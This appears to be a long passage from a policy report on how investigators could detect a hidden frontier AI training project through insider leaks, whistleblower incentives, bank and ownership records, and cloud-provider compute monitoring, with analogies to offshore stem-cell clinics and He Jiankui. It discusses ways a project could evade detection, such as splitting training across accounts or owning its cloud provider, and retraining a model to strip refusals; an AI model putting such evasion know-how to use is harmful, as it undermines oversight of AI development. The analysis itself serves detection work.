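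The result is so low partly because p is tiny and 200 insiders are too few to raise the overall risk much. Grimes was testing theories that would need far more insiders. In his model, a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would almost certainly fail within four years.

Grimes also chose numbers that favour the conspirators. He counted everyone at the National Security Agency as an insider, although he acknowledged that far fewer people probably knew about PRISM. If only 300 of the 30,000 knew, p would be a hundred times higher and the example project's risk over three years would be about 21%. His choices strengthen the case against a moon-landing hoax, because the hoax fails even under assumptions that favour secrecy. For somebody trying to detect a hidden project, they make the estimate a lower bound, not a forecast.

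Some philosophers reject the claim that conspiracies tend to fail, because nobody can count the ones that succeeded. Grimes used only exposed cases, and he accepted that this may make p too high, whereas his inflated head counts make it too low. He thought the head counts had the larger effect, but three cases are too few to show whether he was right.

The three cases are also poor examples of secrets. Public health officials published papers on the Tuskegee study for decades, so the main revelation in 1972 was how wrong the study was. At the FBI, the chemist Frederic Whitehurst spent years writing to superiors who ignored him, and many of the 500 staff may have believed their methods were sound.

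In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes describes exposure as memoryless, so next year's risk does not depend on how long the secret has lasted. But in a real company, a quarrel, a missed bonus or a frightening experiment could lead several people to talk in the same month. Because φ can't exceed 1, the formula also never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, however many careless insiders there are.

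### How often AI labs leak

Nobody has published a count of leaks from AI labs, but one well-known example suggests a much higher rate. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI was working on an unreleased project called Q*, and in July 2024 it described the same project, by then called Strawberry, from an internal document. OpenAI had roughly 1,000 employees in that period, so two leaks in a year would give a p of 0.002, about 500 times Grimes's lowest figure.

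| Assumed p per insider per year | Basis | Chance of exposure, 200 insiders over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000004 | Grimes's lowest case | 0.25% |
| 0.000245 | Grimes's FBI case | 13% |
| 0.00041 | PRISM, if 300 people knew | 21% |
| 0.002 | Two leaks from OpenAI in a year | 63% |

The last row is probably too high for a hidden project. OpenAI is one of the most closely watched companies in the world, and its employees know which reporters to call. Two famous leaks are also not a representative sample of labs. Safe Superintelligence, which had about 20 employees in spring 2025, kept its research methods out of the press in its first year. However, the Strawberry leak revealed one project at a known company, while a similar leak from a hidden project could expose the whole enterprise.

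The plausible range therefore runs from about one in ten to somewhat over one in two, and most of the uncertainty is about how loyal the staff would be. People who joined because they opposed regulation might be slower to talk than ordinary employees. People who know about a project also may not report it. Several scientists knew about the first gene-edited babies before the public did, though informants did help to expose the Khan network, which sold nuclear technology.

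### What a whistleblower could expect

Two studies of how to verify AI agreements between states differ on how useful insiders are likely to be. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart judge that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are likely to be effective and have strong precedents. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe both as simple and available now, but call their effectiveness unclear because whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews depend on how well those accomplices lie.

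Both studies assume that governments have agreed to let inspectors in. An investigator has no right to interview the staff of a private project abroad, so someone would have to come forward. The laws in force in 2026 offer that person little support.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. An engineer who only kept the cluster running might not qualify, but California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Neither law pays a reward, and courts generally presume that California statutes do not apply to events outside the state.

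The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, and has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But it protects reports about breaches of EU law, and the example project might not be breaking any if it sold nothing in Europe. The directive doesn't require member states to offer rewards, and a European court would have little power to reinstate an engineer dismissed by an employer outside Europe.

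American reward schemes are more generous. They pay for information about particular offences, none of which is training a model:

- The SEC pays 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, if a tip about a breach of securities law led to them. A project that lied to its investors could qualify.
- The Treasury's scheme pays the same percentages for tips about money laundering and breaches of sanctions.
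- The Justice Department's pilot programme pays a share of the assets it confiscates from companies. Since May 2025 it has covered trade and customs fraud, which might include false declarations about chips.

Whistleblower reward schemes can pay people abroad. In 2014 the SEC awarded more than $30 million to someone living outside the United States. Protection against dismissal is less likely to cover them. In the same year, a federal appeals court denied it to a Taiwanese compliance officer who said that Siemens had dismissed him for reporting suspected bribery in its business in China.

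The rewards also depend on a government collecting money. A $100 million penalty would bring the informant $10 million to $30 million, or 10 to 30 years' pay at the $1 million average assumed earlier. If the project kept its assets outside the reach of American courts, the informant might get nothing. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too small to fund an incentive, because even a 30% share, if the state paid one, would be less than four months' pay.

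An employee abroad who speaks out could lose the right to live there as well as the job, because a foreign worker's residence permit often depends on the employer. Some countries also treat disclosing an employer's secrets as a crime. Staff are therefore more likely to talk after they have left the country. A whistleblower scheme for hidden AI projects would need to offer help with leaving the country and a fixed payment that did not depend on a fine.

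### Fewer people with AI agents

All of these signs weaken if a project needs fewer people. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, already do much of the routine work at leading labs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published on 18 November 2026. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without human help 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

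The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. That difference suits a hidden project, which has to monitor its training runs day and night but has no customers.

The figures do not show how many researchers a lab could do without. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers had changed which tasks they handed over, so better agents may explain only part of the improvement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and OpenAI has kept hiring.

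If the survey answer is roughly right, a team of 120 with agents could do the work of 200 without them. In Grimes's model, the chance of exposure over three years would then fall from 13% to 8% at the FBI rate, and from 63% to 47% at the rate implied by the OpenAI leaks. For a team of 50, the chances would be about 4% and 25%. Recruiting traces such as job changes, visas and rejected offers would shrink in proportion to the team.

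Experienced people remain hard to replace. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its staff still set research priorities and chose which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. A hidden project might therefore cut its junior engineers first and still need the 20 or 30 veterans whose disappearance is most noticeable. The need for veterans may also shrink. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's Codex agent had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

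AI agents can also leave traces. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices. At that rate, a team of 120 would spend $72 million in a year of 250 working days. If the project bought the agents from a leading lab, that lab would hold an account and a record of the work. The project could instead run an open-weight model on its own chips, which would leave no outside record, but the agents would be some months behind the best and would take computing power away from training.

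Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could design AI systems to refuse work that violates an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. It would also do little against a group that could retrain an open-weight model to remove the refusal.

### The cost of tracking researchers

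Any system that tracked a few thousand AI specialists would mostly watch people who had done nothing wrong. Suppose that 5,000 people have the relevant experience and that 5% of them, or 250, leave each year for start-ups that have not yet been announced. If a hidden project recruited another 25, an investigator who suspected everyone who went quiet would be wrong about ten out of every eleven people.

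Wrong suspicions do harm even when no charge follows. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led it to prosecute university scientists, many of them of Chinese descent. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the next month. A search for hidden AI projects could also wrongly cast suspicion on scientists, because a researcher who returns to a home country with few AI companies would look much like one who joined a secret lab there.

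A list of who can train frontier models, where they live and when they travel would also be dangerous, because it would be valuable to foreign intelligence services and to the hidden project's own recruiters. EU data-protection law covers personal information even when people have posted it themselves, so an organisation would need a legal basis to compile such a list.

Investigators can avoid much of this by starting with the company. If chip records or satellite images have already led them to a site, they could look for the few people connected with its owner. Without such a lead, they could count departures by lab and destination without keeping names, and look more closely only if a large group seems to have joined the same unknown employer.

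## Following the money and the rented computing

An investigator who has a company's name can follow its payments. Banks would handle nearly all of the example project's money, and they have to record who sent and received each payment.

### Who sees each payment

The money would probably come from one backer or a small group. It would pass through a holding company, which exists only to own other companies, to a project company in the host country, and the project company would pay the suppliers.

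| Payment | Approximate sum | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Backer's capital, through the holding company | $4.5 billion plus running costs | Each company's bank; the host's central bank, as foreign investment |
| Chips, servers and networks | $3.1 billion | The seller and its bank; customs officers, as a declared value |
| Land, buildings and utility works | $1.4 billion | Contractors and their banks; the land registry |
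| Electricity | $80 million a year | The power company |
| Technical salaries | $200 million a year | Employees' banks; tax authorities |

Most of these parties would see only their own part of the project. A server builder knows who placed the order but may not know who funded it. The project company's bank would see the most, because it receives the capital and pays the suppliers. Most countries have also adopted rules that require banks to identify the people who own or control their customers.

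A hidden project's bank would probably be in the host country, but American banks might also hold records of its payments. Dollar payments between two foreign companies usually pass through a correspondent bank, an American bank that holds accounts for foreign banks, so a dollar payment from a Gulf holding company to a Taiwanese server builder would normally leave a record in the United States.

Salaries also leave evidence in tax returns. American citizens have to file US returns wherever they live, and those who claim the exemption for foreign earnings have to name their employer. The tax authority could in principle use this information to list the Americans working for a little-known company abroad, but confidentiality law limits who may see the returns.

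### Suspicious activity reports

Banks send the authorities a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks wrong. The American test appears in FinCEN and BIS's *New Reporting Key Term* (2023), a notice from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. A bank must report a transaction if it has reason to suspect any of the following:

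- The money comes from illegal activity, or someone is trying to disguise that it does.
- The customer arranged the transaction to evade bank-reporting rules.
- The transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose.
- Someone is using the bank to commit a crime, including export-control evasion.

If the example project's backer earned the money lawfully and the project's chips needed no licence, the payments might meet none of these conditions. Buying servers for a data centre has an obvious business purpose. The bank could still file a report voluntarily, and might do so if the company's account of its owners did not make sense.

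FinCEN, the American financial intelligence unit, collects suspicious activity reports, analyses them and passes leads to investigators. It received 4.8 million reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), so searching them by name is far more practical than reading through them.

In 88.6% of the investigations that the Internal Revenue Service's criminal division opened that year, a financial institution had already filed a report about the main subject, but only 11.7% of the investigations began with such a report. Bank reports are therefore much more useful for adding to a case than for starting one, and an investigator would get the most from them after chip records or satellite images had supplied a company's name.

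FinCEN can also ask thousands of financial institutions at once whether they hold accounts for a suspect. In 2025 it sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive replies, roughly nine per subject. But these requests require credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering, and secrecy about an AI model would not count as such evidence.

FinCEN relies on the Egmont Group, a network of 182 financial intelligence units, for records abroad. In the same year, FinCEN received 1,131 requests from foreign units and sent 539. Foreign units also volunteered information 888 times. The unit in a hidden project's host country could volunteer what it knew, but it would have little reason to if its government had welcomed the investment.

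Journalists and researchers cannot use these reports, because American law bars banks from revealing that they have filed one. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026) explains that the ban does not cover the underlying facts and documents, so a bank can still question a customer about the source of the customer's funds.

The system also depends on banks' own monitoring, which can fail on a large scale. TD Bank left about $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored over six years, according to the US Justice Department, and FinCEN fined the bank in October 2024.

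### What banks and chip sellers should look for

The 2023 notice lists warning signs of export-control evasion, names AI chips among the goods that deserve scrutiny, and asks banks to mark relevant reports with a code so that BIS can find them. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds warning signs for companies that sell chips. The example project would show some of them.

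| Warning sign | Would the example project show it? |
|---|---|
| The buyer has little or no presence online | Probably |
| The company did not exist before October 2022, when US chip controls began | Probably, as with many AI start-ups |
| The data centre can run more than 10 MW of AI servers | Yes, as with every large AI site |
| The buyer will not name its owners or the end user | Possibly |
| The buyer pays far above the market price | Only if it used middlemen |
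| The data centre lacks the power or cooling for the servers | No |
| The delivery address is a mail centre or freight company | No, if it took delivery at its own site |

FinCEN and BIS caution that no single sign proves evasion. The signs that best fit the example project also fit many lawful companies. BIS wrote its guidance mainly to keep chips from Chinese military and intelligence users.

Smugglers have also left signs in their payments. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes three American cases in which money arrived from China while the paperwork named customers elsewhere:

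- In Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors described a network that shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million of AI chips. One defendant, who has pleaded guilty, received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.
- Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, allegedly bought chips for China in a scheme that brought in nearly $4 million from there.
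- ALX Solutions, a California company, was 20 days younger than the licence requirement for the chips it sold. It allegedly took about $1 million from a Chinese company that its papers did not list as a user.

These payments became evidence in the charges, but that does not show that a bank flagged them. A project that paid for its own chips would not create this mismatch between payer and user.

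Banks may also spot a suspicious payment only after it has gone through. BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) explains that banks anywhere in the world may not finance an item under US export rules if they know of a violation, and that ignoring a high probability of one counts as knowledge. But BIS does not expect banks to check most payments for warning signs before they go through. It recommends real-time checks only against certain lists of restricted parties, which would not include a new company. For other payments, it asks banks to review transactions afterwards and refuse further business if they cannot resolve a concern.

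That approach works against a smuggler who makes many purchases. But the example project might pay for most of its hardware in a few large instalments, and the servers could have left the factory before anyone reviewed the payments.

### What the reports have produced

The best published figures concern Russia. In June 2022, FinCEN and BIS asked banks to look for companies helping Russia evade export controls. FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* counted 333 reports citing this request by July 2023, only about one in 14,000 of all the reports that banks and other firms filed in that period. Banks filed 96% of the 333 reports, which together covered almost $1 billion of suspicious activity, though that sum includes attempted payments and some repeated reports.

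Matthew Axelrod, then the head of enforcement at BIS, said in May 2023 that one in three of these reports had been "directly useful and actioned by us in some way", a rate he considered well above average, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Recent Export Control Enforcement Actions 'Just the Beginning,' BIS Official Says* (2023). FinCEN reported that BIS used the reports to open investigations and to add companies to its Entity List of restricted buyers. Axelrod was judging his own agency's programme, and "actioned" can mean much less than a seizure or a conviction.

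Some of the transactions dated back to April 2016, six years before the request. Banks can therefore find old payments once told what to look for, and they might do the same for AI projects if a government asked. But a bank rarely knew exactly what its customer had exported, and had to infer it from the customer's line of business, invoices or public sources.

FinCEN has since focused mostly on other issues. Most of the 12 alerts, notices and analyses it published in the 2025 fiscal year dealt with drug cartels, terrorism and fraud, and only one, on Iran, covered the purchase of weapons technology. It returned to the subject in May 2026 with an alert on the shell companies and financiers that serve Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Willkie's *FinCEN warns financial institutions of the risk of supporting IRGC procurement networks* (2026).

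Banks may soon have even less reason to examine a lawful AI company. Morrison Foerster reports that American regulators have proposed requiring banks to build FinCEN's priorities into their risk assessments and concentrate on higher-risk customers. None of the priorities FinCEN set in 2021 concerned AI training.

### Private fortunes and state funds

A company that raises money from many investors has to explain itself to each of them. A company with a single backer avoids this, and several hundred people are worth more than $5 billion.

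But most such fortunes consist of shares, and selling them can leave a public trace. In the United States, directors, senior officers and holders of more than 10% of a listed company must report a sale within two business days. In April 2022, such filings showed that Elon Musk had sold about $8.5 billion of Tesla shares in a few days while he was arranging to buy Twitter. An investigator could look for large sales with no announced purpose, but a sale does not reveal what the seller will buy. An owner who takes profits from a private company makes no such public filing, and a loan against shares may be known only to the lender.

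A friendly sovereign wealth fund, which invests a government's money, could also supply the whole sum. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state funds, managed about $330 billion at the end of 2024, so $4.5 billion would have been about 1.4% of its assets. Norway's fund publishes every holding, but others disclose much less. A fund that invested in the example project might answer to the same government as the host's financial intelligence unit, and foreign requests for information might then get little response.

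### Ownership registers

An investigator who finds the project company still needs to learn who owns it. A beneficial ownership register lists the people who ultimately own or control a company, rather than the companies or nominees that hold its shares.

The United States began to build a register of companies' beneficial owners under the Corporate Transparency Act but has largely abandoned it. In August 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* that American companies would never have to report their owners, and that FinCEN would delete what Americans had already reported. Some foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report, but only their non-American owners. An American billionaire behind a hidden project would therefore not appear in the register through either kind of company.

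Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to overturn the rule and stop the deletion of records, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. It was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun deleting them. Banks run their own checks on companies that open accounts, so losing the register matters most to investigators who do not yet know which bank to ask.

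Registers elsewhere vary in how open and reliable they are. The United Kingdom's is free to search and names people who hold more than 25% of a company, but the government began requiring them to prove their identity only in November 2025. In the European Union, the Court of Justice struck down general public access to the registers in 2022, and later legislation gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists. In countries whose registers are closed or unchecked, outsiders usually depend on court cases or leaks to learn who owns a company.

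Leaks can take years to produce results. The 2016 Panama Papers, files from the law firm Mossack Fonseca, exposed the owners of many offshore companies. Ten years later, in July 2026, Swedbank agreed to pay $50 million to settle claims by New York's financial regulator that the bank had withheld information from the regulator about its dealings with the firm and related parties.

FinCEN has also withdrawn a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border payments, Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports. This makes little difference here because the project's payments to suppliers would far exceed the existing $3,000 threshold.

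### How small the sum looks in 2026

In early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft forecast capital spending of roughly $650 billion for the year, mostly on AI data centres. The example project's $4.5 billion is 0.7% of that, or about two and a half days of the four companies' combined spending. If the world's stock of AI chips grew from about 20 million to 52 million H100e during 2026, vendors delivered the equivalent of the project's cluster about once a day.

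A search for unusually large data-centre payments would mostly find lawful ones. A bank in Singapore or London that handles such payments every week would have no reason to question one from a hidden project.

The sum would be much more conspicuous in a small economy. Central banks record foreign investment in their balance-of-payments statistics, which most publish every quarter. In a country that normally attracts $2 billion of foreign investment a year, the project would more than triple the annual total. Economists at the central bank and the International Monetary Fund would want to know why, as would local journalists.

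### What a cloud provider can see

A project that rents its chips would need no customs declaration, building site or grid connection of its own. The chips' owner would have records of these, along with a contract and a customer file. At the rates in the Reflection AI contract, renting 100,000 H100e would cost about $1.8 billion a year. For a deal that size, the provider's executives, lawyers and probably its lenders would meet the customer.

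Accounting rules may also expose the contract. American listed companies must disclose when a single customer supplies 10% or more of their revenue, although they do not always have to name it. A customer paying $1.8 billion a year would reach that threshold at any provider with annual revenue of $18 billion or less. When the cloud company CoreWeave went public in March 2025, its filings showed that Microsoft had supplied 62% of its 2024 revenue.

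Providers also measure the work itself. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, draw on earlier research by Lennart Heim and colleagues to describe what providers can record:

- The customer states in advance how many servers it wants, with which chips and for how long.
- Providers already monitor traffic between servers, data entering and leaving the cluster, and energy use in order to maintain their equipment.
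- Some also record how busy each chip and its memory are.
- They do not collect the customer's code, training data or settings, because that would violate its privacy.

Customer files hold names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and login times. These identify the person who opened the account, who may work for a company with undisclosed owners.

### Know-your-customer rules for rented chips

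American banks have a general legal duty to identify their customers, but American cloud providers do not. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Neither requirement had taken effect by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

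The rules since then have concentrated on China. In its 2025 guidance, BIS called it a warning sign if a cloud company cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. In January 2026, BIS began allowing some sales of AI chips to China, provided that buyers run know-your-customer checks and block remote access by users from eight restricted jurisdictions. A day earlier, the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would put remote use of advanced chips explicitly under export law.

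On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to block Chinese AI companies and other restricted parties from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule covers servers as well as chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers tell the department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

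The November rule would not stop a private group with no Chinese or other restricted owners from renting a cluster. It may still help investigators, because a provider has to learn who its customers are to decide whether the rule applies.

### Companies that rent chips abroad

Most of the known cases of renting chips in another country involve Chinese companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The telecoms company Indosat had bought them for about $100 million. The following month, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had gained access to a cluster of about 15,000 Blackwell chips that a Japanese company, Datasection, was running in Osaka.

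US rules at the time did not generally forbid such rentals, so these companies were not hiding an offence. But their cases show that a cluster's user can be in a different country from its owner, and that the public may learn about the arrangement only from reporters. The example project would need about 39,500 GB200s, 17 times as many chips as the Indonesian cluster and more than twice as many as the Japanese one.

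### Detecting a large job across several accounts

A rule that applies above a compute threshold is easy to avoid if nobody adds up separate rentals. Seferis and Fist argue that providers could probably detect a large training job even if a customer divided it among several accounts or providers. Their method relies on four measurements:

- the total number of operations
- the speed at which the chips perform them
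- the capacity of the links between servers
- the amount of data that separate jobs send one another

A provider would classify a job as training if its operations, speed and links all exceeded set limits, and as possible training if only one or two did. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations per job, 1% of the legal threshold of 10^26, so that part of a larger run would still attract attention. Other activity on the same chips can increase these measurements but not reduce them.

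The provider would then add up all of a customer's possible training jobs that ran one after another, plus simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. It would flag the customer for inspection if the total crossed the legal threshold, or if the combined speed was high enough to train a frontier model in less than three or four years.

The speed test is very sensitive. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 1,000 H100s at top speed. The example project would exceed this limit a hundredfold, but many lawful customers would exceed it too, since 1,000 H100e cost only about $18 million a year at the rental price used earlier. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be able to pay for frontier training, but with a limit this low, inspectors would have to examine far more companies.

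The method also rests on five assumptions, and some hold better than others.

| Assumption | How well it holds in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training | Doubtful; five companies owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, but smaller providers now sign very large contracts |
| Providers can measure each job without reading the customer's code | Largely holds; they already collect most of the data |
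| Providers know who their customers are | Partly holds; they know the account holder, but not always the owner |
| Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body | Does not hold; Seferis and Fist call it only partially implemented |
| Customers want to finish training within about 18 months | Plausible, because a slower project would fall far behind |

The lack of shared reporting is the most serious gap. Each provider sees only the part of a job that it runs, so it cannot work out a customer's total use. Seferis and Fist think the obstacle to shared reporting is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. Better ownership records would also help, since an inspector has to know that two accounts belong to the same people before combining their use.

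Seferis and Fist identify one technical way that detection could fail. If separate clusters could train a frontier model together while exchanging almost no data, the links between their jobs would disappear. The experiments they cite cut this traffic 500-fold, but with small models on 32 chips. They argue that at frontier scale even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be large and would recur at regular intervals. They did not test their reasoning on real customers, and the public records of cloud jobs they found do not represent frontier training.

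Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think it is probably difficult to tell what chips are doing from outside measurements such as power use, though temporary access to the code would make it easier. But they were considering a government that controls its own data centres and wants to deceive inspectors. A tenant in someone else's data centre has much less control, because the provider owns the measuring equipment and can end the contract.

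That advantage disappears if the provider is part of the project. A backer who owned a cloud company could rent its chips to another company he controlled, and the provider's customer checks would be useless. Investigators would have to examine the provider like any other owner of a large cluster, starting with its chip purchases, site and funding sources.

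## What offshore stem-cell clinics and gene-edited babies show

Other fields offer evidence about how secret work comes to light. Clinics have sold unapproved stem-cell treatments for about two decades, often in countries with looser rules than their patients' home countries. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, whom he had created in secret. Several American companies have since explored editing embryos, and some have considered working abroad.

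### Clinics that advertise

Stem cells can renew themselves and develop into other kinds of cell. Doctors have long used them to treat blood cancers, but clinics also inject them for arthritis, multiple sclerosis, autism and other conditions without good evidence that this works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most of these products as drugs or similar treatments, so a company must show in clinical trials that they are safe and effective before selling them. The FDA exempts some procedures in which a doctor returns a patient's own cells to them with little processing.

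Some companies moved their treatments abroad after coming into conflict with this rule. The FDA sued Regenerative Sciences, a Colorado company, in 2010 for growing patients' cells in a laboratory before injecting them. The company lost, and offered the treatment in the Cayman Islands instead. Celltex, of Houston, began treating patients in Mexico after an FDA warning letter in 2012. Costa Rica's health ministry stopped a clinic from giving stem-cell treatments in 2010, but the clinic's American owner had another in Panama, which continued to take foreign patients.

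Próspera, a privately run economic zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets companies choose which country's regulations to follow. The American start-up Minicircle has sold an experimental gene therapy to visitors there. Honduras's supreme court ruled in September 2024 that such zones were unconstitutional, but Próspera kept operating.

Offshore stem-cell companies needed patients willing to travel, so they advertised openly in English, and the FDA could read the advertisements. Many others stayed in the United States. *The American stem cell sell in 2021* (Turner, 2021) reports that in March 2021, 1,480 American businesses were selling unapproved stem-cell treatments at 2,754 clinics, more than studies had found in any other country. In 2016, Turner and the biologist Paul Knoepfler had found 351 businesses and 570 clinics. They started looking into American clinics after patients and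 readers of Knoepfler's blog asked about them, according to the University of California.

Turner found the clinics with ordinary web searches, Google Maps and automatic alerts for new pages. Better searching accounts for part of the increase since 2016, but the alerts also caught many companies announcing that they had just opened. He may have detected those clinics within days of their opening. The survey shows only that clinics that advertise are easy to find. It does not give a detection rate, because his count would miss any clinic that relied on word of mouth.

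Evidence from injured patients arrives much more slowly. *Potential Outbreak of Extrapulmonary Mycobacterium abscessus subspecies massiliense Infections* (Nguyen, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) traces hard-to-treat infections in three patients from Arizona and Colorado to stem-cell treatment in Mexico in 2022. *Mycobacterium abscessus Meningitis Associated with Stem Cell Treatment During Medical Tourism* (Wolf, Money and colleagues, 2023) describes a Colorado patient who developed meningitis after a clinic in Mexico injected cells into the fluid around the spinal cord to treat multiple sclerosis.

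American doctors could make the connection because the patients came home, and state health departments could look for similar cases. Haseltine's *Unregulated Stem Cell Clinics Endanger Patients And Limit Research* reports that the Pew Charitable Trusts found at least 360 people who had suffered serious infections, lasting disability or death by 2019. That is about one person for every eight clinics Turner counted two years later. Even allowing for the many unreported injuries, an investigator who waited for patients to fall ill would have missed most clinics for years.

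### Why the clinics stayed open

Finding the clinics did not close them. In November 2017 the FDA gave businesses three years to find out whether their products needed approval, according to Molteni (2021), in *Bioethicist Leigh Turner on the worrisome boom in unregulated stem cell clinics*. It later extended the period to May 2021. Few businesses used the time to comply. Many new ones opened, perhaps because they expected little enforcement.

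By the time of Turner's article, the FDA had sent 38 formal letters alleging violations and contacted another 400 businesses to say it had seen their advertisements. Together, these reached at most about 30% of the businesses he found. The agency had won one permanent injunction and was seeking another. Most of the businesses were still selling stem-cell products after the grace period ended.

The injunction also came slowly. Three women lost much of their sight in 2015 after a Florida clinic injected cells from their own fat into their eyes, but a court did not order the company, U.S. Stem Cell, to stop selling the treatment until June 2019. In the other case, which the FDA brought in 2018 against a Californian network of clinics, a trial court ruled for the clinics in 2022, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2024. Since July 2025, a law in Florida, where Turner had counted 333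 clinics, has allowed doctors to offer some unapproved stem-cell treatments.

If an agency could not close clinics in its own country, it could do even less about one in Panama. An AI project in a welcoming country could be similarly out of reach. Foreign officials might know its address and still have no practical way to stop it.

### He Jiankui's 29 months of secrecy

He Jiankui trained in the United States and worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable the CCR5 gene in human embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. He did this work in China. *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (Antonio Regalado, MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports that Chinese guidance to fertility clinics had prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos since 2003, though it may not have had the force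 of law. The case is therefore mainly evidence about secrecy, not about escaping a jurisdiction.

According to official findings reproduced in *Making sense of it all*, an article on the ethics of the case, the work began in June 2016, when He secretly formed a team that included foreigners. Between March 2017 and November 2018 he recruited eight couples, using forged ethics documents. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so his team had healthy people take the blood tests in the couples' place. Like the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, the substitutes defeated a check that relied on what the inspected party presented.

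Meanwhile, in early 2017, He attended a meeting in Berkeley, California, where scientists and ethicists discussed gene editing, according to an Associated Press (AP) story in Sentinel Colorado. The same year he gave a talk at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State about his experiments on mice, monkeys and more than 300 human embryos, and a recording went onto YouTube. He warned the audience that a single failure "could kill the whole field". On 10 June 2017 he met two couples in Shenzhen to discuss whether they would take part, as Cohen (2019) recounts in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*.

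He Jiankui entered the study in a Chinese registry of clinical trials on 8 November 2018, long after it had begun, according to an AP report reproduced by East Tennessee State University. Regalado found the entry and related documents online. They described a plan to edit embryos and transfer them to women's wombs, and included results of genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks. He Jiankui would not say whether any child had been born.

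MIT Technology Review published the story on 25 November. The AP soon reported He Jiankui's claim that a woman in the trial had given birth to twin girls that month, and he released a promotional video. He spoke at an international gene-editing summit in Hong Kong on 28 November, and the Chinese government ordered his team to stop the next day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018).

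The work was detected about 29 months after the team formed, but only 17 days after the registry entry. No regulator, hospital or ethics committee had publicly exposed it before then.

### Caught, or about to announce it?

He Jiankui was already preparing to make his work public when Regalado's story exposed it. An AP photographer took his picture during an interview in Shenzhen on 10 October, and the AP had been talking to him and his colleagues for at least seven weeks before it published its story, according to Stanford Law School. He had also hired an American public-relations specialist, Ryan Ferrell, commissioned a poll of 4,700 people in China on gene editing and started speaking to ethics advisers.

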